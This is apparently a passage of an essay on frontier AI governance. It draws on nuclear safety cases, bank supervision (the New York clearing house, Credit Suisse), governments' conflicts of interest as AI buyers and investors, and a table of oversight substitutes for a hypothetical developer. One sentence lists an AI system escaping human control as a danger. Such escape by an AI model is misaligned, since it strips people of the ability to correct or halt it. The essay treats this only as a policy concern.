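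Nuclear licensing is useful mainly because it starts before the plant is built, when the operator has to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant will be acceptably safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies this to training. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment before each one, and perhaps eventually need approval. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), another proposal would require developers to show that risks stay below set limits.

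Engineers can calculate a good deal about a reactor before loading the fuel, but an AI developer can't predict exactly which abilities a training run will produce. An early safety case for AI would therefore have to rest on the company's security, its monitoring and the points at which it would stop. The company would then need to revise the case as the model improved.

### What bank supervision does and does not show

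Banking is in some ways the closest comparison. A bank changes constantly, so supervisors watch the whole institution instead of approving a single product. Supervisors can also give orders, unlike embedded evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the examples of freezing a product, blocking a dividend and making the bank raise capital.

The New York clearing house, cited as a precedent for supervision without a law, began in 1853 as a way for banks to settle payments with one another. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined that bank's books and published the result. In a crisis, members also issued joint loan certificates and shared the losses, so each had a strong reason to care whether the others were sound.

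AI developers have less reason than nuclear operators to care about each other's safety. An accident at one developer may damage the whole industry's reputation, but it may also send customers to its competitors. Congress could give developers a shared financial stake in safety, as it did for nuclear operators. If the damages from an accident at any American reactor exceed its operator's insurance, all the other operators have to contribute. A similar rule for AI would give each developer a financial reason to support inspections of its least careful competitor.

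The clearing house also had trouble with firms outside it. In 1903 it told trust companies, which were lightly regulated competitors of banks, to hold more cash if they wanted to keep using its services. Most left. In 1907 a run by depositors forced the Knickerbocker Trust to close, and the panic spread. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. The clearing house is decent evidence both that competitors can supervise one another for a while and that the firms most in need of supervision may leave.

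Credit Suisse shows that legal powers and good access aren't enough either. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, but never used its strongest power. Over a weekend in March 2023, the government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to take over Credit Suisse. FINMA said afterwards that it needed stronger tools.

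Timidity alone doesn't explain the failure of Credit Suisse, which still met its capital requirements when it failed. Customers had lost confidence in the bank and withdrawn more than 100 billion francs in the last three months of 2022, a danger the capital requirements didn't measure. A frontier model could likewise pass every hacking test and then cause harm in a way nobody had tested. The case therefore supports giving a supervisor broad discretion as well as firm thresholds, and requiring it to explain in writing why repeated warnings haven't led to an order.

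### The government is not a neutral referee

Replacing weak company bodies with a state regulator can rest on the mistaken assumption that the state has no interests of its own. A state may have a conflict of interest if it needs a developer's models for its own work. Anthropic had a $200 million defence contract before its dispute with the Pentagon, according to the Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI*. *In Claude We Trust?* (Shany, 2026) mentions reports that the US military used Claude in targeting decisions.

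Governments also invest in the AI industry. The United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. A government that profits from an AI company's growth loses money when somebody halts the company's model.

Because the government also buys AI models, an official may wrongly hesitate to halt one that soldiers rely on, or may threaten a halt to get better contract terms. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the second worry hard to dismiss. Moving the decision from the Defense Department to the Commerce Department helps only a little, because the president controls both.

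Hall distinguishes three dangers that people tend to group as "AI dictatorship": a company becomes too powerful to control, a government uses AI to crush opposition, or an AI system escapes human control. Giving the executive a strong power to halt models helps against a dominant company and a dangerous system, but it may make the government more dangerous. Amodei reaches a similar conclusion and wants checks on both companies and governments, a position that is hard to dispute even though it suits a company in conflict with the government.

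The government's own models also need an examiner. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that defence and intelligence programmes keep records of important decisions, and that officials be allowed to classify the contents of these records but not their existence. Legislators could make this a condition of funding. Without such a requirement, a developer might face a strict audit of the model it sells to hospitals but no audit of the version it sells to the army.

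### What to borrow and what to replace

| Comparison | What carries over | Substitute for the part that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Branches of government | Different people examine, decide and hear appeals | An agreement that a public official can enforce in court |
| Constitution | Written principles that outsiders can read | A separate promise about halts that the company can't amend alone |
| Inspector general | An insider with full access | A right to report to a regulator, and public notice of her dismissal |
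| Constitutional rights | Protection for people who object, and fair notice | A whistleblower law that covers evaluators, and minimum notice for customers |
| State self-restraint | Internal stops for short repairs and the company's own failures | A law that binds all leading developers |
| Aviation | Incident reporting and approval of major changes | Tests that examiners repeat for each new model |
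| Drug approval | The developer's burden of proof and gradual access | Examiners who attack the safeguards as criminals would |
| Nuclear licensing | A safety case before work begins | Further checks during training, and a separate decision before anyone publishes weights |
| Bank supervision | Continuous access and a range of powers | A deadline for acting on repeated warnings or explaining why not |
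| Neutral state referee | Public authority to order a halt | A judge to confirm the order, and disclosure of the government's contracts and investments |

Developers could adopt several of these substitutes without waiting for Congress. Larkfield could agree to announce any dismissal of its internal auditor, promise customers 60 days' notice of non-urgent changes, and let examiners attack every new version of Wren. It could take these steps even if its competitors didn't, and they would burden it far less than a 20-week delay. But developers can't create a law that binds all leading developers, and an internal power to halt a model depends most on such a law when competitors are close.
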